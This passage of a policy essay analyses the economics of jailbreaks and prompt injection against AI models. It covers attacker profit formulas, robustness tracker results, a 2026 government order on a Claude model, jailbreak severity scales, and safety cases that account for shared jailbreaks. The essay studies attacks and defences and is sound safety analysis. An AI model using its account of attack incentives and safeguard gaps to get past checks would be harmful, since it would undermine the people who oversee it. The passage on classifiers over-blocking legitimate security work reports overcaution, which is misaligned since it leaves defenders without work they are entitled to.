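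The calculation is different when each person needs separate preparation. If that preparation costs s per person, the attacker makes pg − c − s per attempt on average, and N doesn't affect whether this is positive. With the same figures and $15 of preparation, he loses an average of $6 per person whether he approaches ten people or ten million. With $5 of preparation, he makes an average of $4 per person, even if he approaches only one. Many real frauds fall between these cases because a scammer can send one phishing email to thousands of people, so the cost of writing it is paid only once, like C.

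For copies of a model, the search cost that deters a profit-seeking attacker rises in proportion to N, but the other terms can matter more. If pg is less than c, every use loses money, and reaching more copies adds to the loss. In the example, this happens when p falls below 5% or g below $2. But an attacker who plants an injection on a web page may pay almost nothing per use, so a model that resists the injection 99% of the time can still be worth attacking. If c is one cent and p is 1%, the attacker makes 19 cents per copy, or $19,000 from 100,000 copies.

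The value of a quick repair depends on how soon someone notices the attack. Suppose the attacker reaches 1,000 copies an hour and the developer needs 16 hours for a repair, as Sangfor typically did. If the repair starts immediately, the attacker reaches 16,000 copies, which justifies spending up to $144,000 on the search. If nobody notices the attack for the first day, he reaches 40,000 copies, which justifies spending up to $360,000.

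With a jailbreak, N is the number of times people use it, and the person who finds it doesn't have to be one of the users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Anthropic's warning that researchers with no well-paid way to report a jailbreak may be tempted to sell it on a black market. A thousand buyers paying $50 each would cover a $50,000 search that none of them could have afforded alone.

### Attackers outside the calculation

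Some attackers don't seek profit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, explosives and attack planning. Such a group can go ahead whenever C is within its budget, however many copies are deployed. Quick repair also helps less against a group that needs an answer only once, because the group may get that answer before anyone notices the exploit.

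The number of copies also matters little when a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose a successful misuse would do $10 billion of damage, and an attacker with a jailbreak has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. One attacker using one copy then causes $1 million of expected damage. Running a thousand copies instead of a million would not reduce that figure, as long as the attacker could still open a session. The risk depends instead on how many people want to cause such harm and have access to the model.

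Even when criminals want money, the condition shows only whether an attack is profitable, not how much harm it does. A stolen document might earn the thief $20 but cost its owner thousands. Since nobody can estimate C precisely, a developer should probably allow a larger margin for error when victims could lose much more than the attacker gains.

### Near-perfect resistance and the Fable 5 order

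The strictest policy would be to keep a model from wide release until almost nothing can break it. The argument for this policy is that when one success is enough for catastrophic misuse, even a small failure rate is too high if many determined attackers try.

Recent tests suggest that no current model would be robust enough. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched a public tracker of its own test results in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, prompt injections compromised the two best models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. They compromised the worst model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% of the time.

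Gray Swan also tests how well safeguards hold up against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of a break within one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts against Astra would have about an even chance of producing at least one break. A single break is far less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, but a model that breaks 1.4% of the time is not close to perfectly robust.

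Some researchers think perfect robustness is impossible in principle. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in a security newsletter, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, who also worked on the US taxonomy of attacks. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that certain formal systems always leave some true statements unprovable, to the rules and filters around AI models. It concludes that no finite set of them can stop every harmful prompt. The essay infers that better engineering can't close the gap. Some exploit will always exist, but an attacker's profit depends on the cost of finding it, and engineering can raise that cost a great deal.

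The US government came closest to applying a standard of near-perfect robustness with its June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5. It did not explain its concern in detail, so outsiders have to infer the standard. Anthropic read the order to mean that one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall. It objected that applying that standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

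If the government meant that, the objection is sound. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the claim about other developers, but AISI's record of breaking every system it tests supports it. But the government may have had a less sweeping standard in mind. The order applied only to foreign nationals, which suggests officials were worried about who had access as well as how robust the model was. Fable 5 also had the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5, so they may have feared that a narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one.

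The government also lifted the order after 18 days, although Anthropic had not claimed to have made jailbreaks impossible. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, independently verified the 99% success rate of the company's new classifier. The standard for returning to the market was therefore much lower in practice than the one Anthropic read into the order. The government seems to have required a fix for the known jailbreak and promises of closer cooperation.

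Anthropic cited the model's "hundreds of millions" of users as a reason against the recall. Having that many users makes a recall more disruptive, but it also makes an exploit more valuable to attackers. Anthropic's better argument is that other models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. If so, attackers gain almost nothing from each use of the exploit, and the number of users hardly matters. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules based on technical facts.

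### Narrow or expensive exploits, with monitoring

Anthropic aims to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to use monitoring to catch those that succeed. In the profit condition, a narrow jailbreak usually has a smaller g, an expensive search has a larger C, and monitoring reduces N. Before the suspension was lifted, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal cyber jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually.

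The main weakness is that "very expensive" is not quantified. Timm and colleagues estimated a lower bound of $14,200 for the cost of a search on Fable 5. An attacker who earned $9 per use would recover that amount after about 1,600 uses. The $9 is only illustrative, since their jailbreaks were for weapons and cyberattacks, not small frauds, and the true search cost may be much higher. But a developer can't judge whether an exploit is expensive enough without estimating what attackers would gain and how many copies they could reach.

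Anthropic also argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This argument is reasonable as an objection to singling out one model, but weaker as a general standard, because each new release would only have to be about as safe as the last, and the total risk could grow with the number of models and users.

Strong safeguards also hinder legitimate users. In an account of its cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four categories. It prohibits uses such as ransomware. It also expects to block "high-risk dual use", such as testing a company's defences by trying to break in, until it has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. Low-risk work that could help attackers or defenders is often allowed, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of it as a safety margin. They are not meant to block ordinary work such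 as debugging, though they sometimes do. Because of the safety margin, the system switched Resilient Cyber's writer to an older model when he asked Fable 5 for research on jailbreaks.

The margin is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening it makes attacks harder, but it also makes the model less useful to people who defend computer systems, and some of the attackers they face will have other tools.

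### Limits on what a model can do

Many security specialists assume that someone will eventually manipulate the model. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft recommends this "zero-trust" approach, which includes restricting a model's access to sensitive data. Companies should also limit what agents can do and require human approval for sensitive actions.

Resilient Cyber makes the same case for hard limits on agents. The harm a jailbreak would do in a particular business depends on what the business allows the model to do, so no figure for the model's robustness could show how large that harm would be.

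The profit condition gives a reason to prefer such limits when a model has very many copies. An attacker can make up for a higher search cost by reaching more copies, but if restricted permissions reduce g enough that pg is less than c, more copies don't help. In the example with a $1 cost per use, limiting the gain to less than $2 would be enough. When each use costs one cent and works half the time, the gain would have to fall below two cents, which is probably unrealistic for an agent with access to anything valuable.

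When a model's answer is itself harmful, a developer would have to remove the dangerous knowledge or restrict who can use the model, because limiting its tool permissions would make no difference.

### A minimum of known defences

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI propose that a model should at least have the defences that several developers already use against easily found attacks. They don't try to define how much robustness is enough, which they consider a complex question because attackers vary and look for the weakest point.

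Version 1.0 of this Minimal Standard, published in July 2026, covers a defined set of jailbreak techniques and combinations. No known or easily discovered jailbreak from that set should reliably get a model to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A model that fails can be broken in ways that competitors already prevent. The set leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues plan to cover in later versions. They acknowledge that a model may pass and still be insecure.

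The standard has an advantage when attackers can choose between models, because making the strongest models ten times more expensive to break would not affect someone who could get the same help from the weakest. Raising the weakest model's cost per jailbreak from $58 to $14,000, roughly the lower bound for the strongest, would increase that person's costs about 240-fold. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the minimum when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

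The minimum standard of robustness doesn't depend on the number of copies, so a model with a thousand users has to meet the same standard as one with a hundred million, although an exploit against the second could be worth far more. The standard also follows industry practice, so it rises when developers improve their defences but not when models become more dangerous. If every developer's safeguards were inadequate, a model with inadequate safeguards could still meet the standard.

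Timm and colleagues recommend layers of protection, such as separate screening of a model's input, reasoning and output, and compare a model protected this way to an aeroplane that can land after losing an engine. The comparison holds only to the extent that the layers fail independently, and it doesn't apply to downloaded copies whose owners remove the layers. Open-weight models generally did worse in Gray Swan's tests, according to iAfrica.

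### How developers score the severity of a jailbreak

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic proposed a common severity scale so that developers and governments could discuss jailbreaks consistently. The draft, published in July 2026, covers cyber jailbreaks and has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

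A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four axes. The Frontier Model Forum's framework of November 2026 has four similar factors. The Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has asked for public comments by 21 December.

| Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 | What it assesses | Closest term in the profit condition |
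|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | What the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities | g |
| Breadth | Capability scope | How wide a range of harmful tasks it unlocks | g |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | How much effort and skill it takes to use | c and p |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | C |

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools that attackers already have. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is considered only informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

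By this logic, the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 order would apparently be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that other models could produce the same results. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it drafted the scale that would give its own disputed case a zero, although the reasoning about existing tools is sound. An awkward consequence is that when a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model add less to what attackers can already do and so rate as less severe, even though attackers as a whole now have more help.

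The discoverability axis also depends on secrecy. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but the confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise would tend to lower the score even though another attacker might find the same jailbreak independently.

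The four axes, as Anthropic describes them, don't measure how many copies or users are exposed, and neither do the Forum's four factors, as Kumari lists them. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

Parts of Anthropic's draft come close to measuring exposure. Its breadth axis includes whether a technique lets an attacker hit many targets. Assessors can also raise the final level, but not lower it, if a jailbreak has no quick fix. A slow fix can give an attacker time to reach more copies. Assessors can also raise the level for a single very damaging output, such as a newly discovered critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. This rule partly covers harms that require only one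 success.

Leaving out N does little harm when a developer decides which jailbreak of one model to fix first, since every jailbreak of that model can reach the same copies, but it matters when someone compares models or considers a recall. A jailbreak that worked equally well on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could get the same score for both, even though far fewer people had access to Mythos 5.

Another scale, from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives higher scores for transfer between models but does not count how many copies of a model replication can reach. The score is out of ten, with 25% of the weight on the share of developers affected, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how many subjects the jailbreak works for and 30% on the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five developers and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and gives answers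 of 80% quality scores 6.95. A jailbreak that affected just one of those models but had perfect marks for subjects and quality would score 6.65, regardless of how many users the model had.

Resilient Cyber warns that software security has already had a similar problem. CVSS scores measure how severe a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or whether a particular organisation is exposed. US federal agencies long used these scores to set repair deadlines, but the government has replaced them with a framework that weighs such circumstances. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of a competing project to score AI flaws, so he isn't a neutral judge of Anthropic's draft. Still, his point suggests it would be sensible to score the jailbreak itself and separately estimate how many copies it can reach and what they are allowed to do.

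### Safety cases and shared jailbreaks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can base a safety case for misuse on how long red-teamers take to find a jailbreak. The developer argues that few people who want to misuse the model have the skill and patience to search for that long, and that the harm those few could do is acceptably small. Timm and colleagues write that a full safety case also requires detailed risk modelling and a comprehensive approach to security.

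Suppose 10,000 people a year want to misuse a model, and a jailbreak takes 100 hours to find. If one in a thousand is able and willing to search for that long, ten succeed each year. A developer might consider this acceptable if most of the ten would do only minor harm.

This estimate assumes that everyone searches alone. If one of the ten publishes the jailbreak, the other 9,990 may need only minutes to use it, as AISI's experts did when they reused a public attack.

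A more realistic estimate has to include sharing. Let M be the number of people who want to misuse the model each year, F the share of them who would find a jailbreak alone, k the number of jailbreaks that finders share each year, and τ (tau) the time in years before the developer repairs each one. If everyone hears about a shared jailbreak immediately and the periods don't overlap, the number who succeed is roughly

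MF + kMτ.

With five shared jailbreaks a year and a week to repair each one, about 960 people succeed using a shared jailbreak, compared with ten who succeed alone. If repairs take a day, the 960 falls to about 140. If a single jailbreak stays usable for 240 days, as at least one did on early versions of ChatGPT, about 6,600 people can use it. These figures are too high to the extent that news of a jailbreak spreads slowly or finders keep it secret, but they show how a long search time can give false reassurance.

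Making jailbreaks harder to find still helps limit sharing, because fewer people will have one to share and those who do may guard it more carefully. Developers publish little that would show how much this reduces k. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to collect and grade reports of jailbreaks, and to publish how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them. These records would help outsiders estimate τ and set a lower limit on k. The true k could be higher because some people share jailbreaks without reporting them.

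A safety case that covers prompt injection also needs the profit condition. One attacker can use the same exploit on many victims' copies without sharing it, so a count of successful attackers would understate the harm.

For an open-weight model, τ has no upper limit, because owners of downloaded copies may never install a repair. A long search time can then delay misuse but can't keep it rare, so the safety case would have to rely on evidence that the model can't give much dangerous help even without its safeguards.
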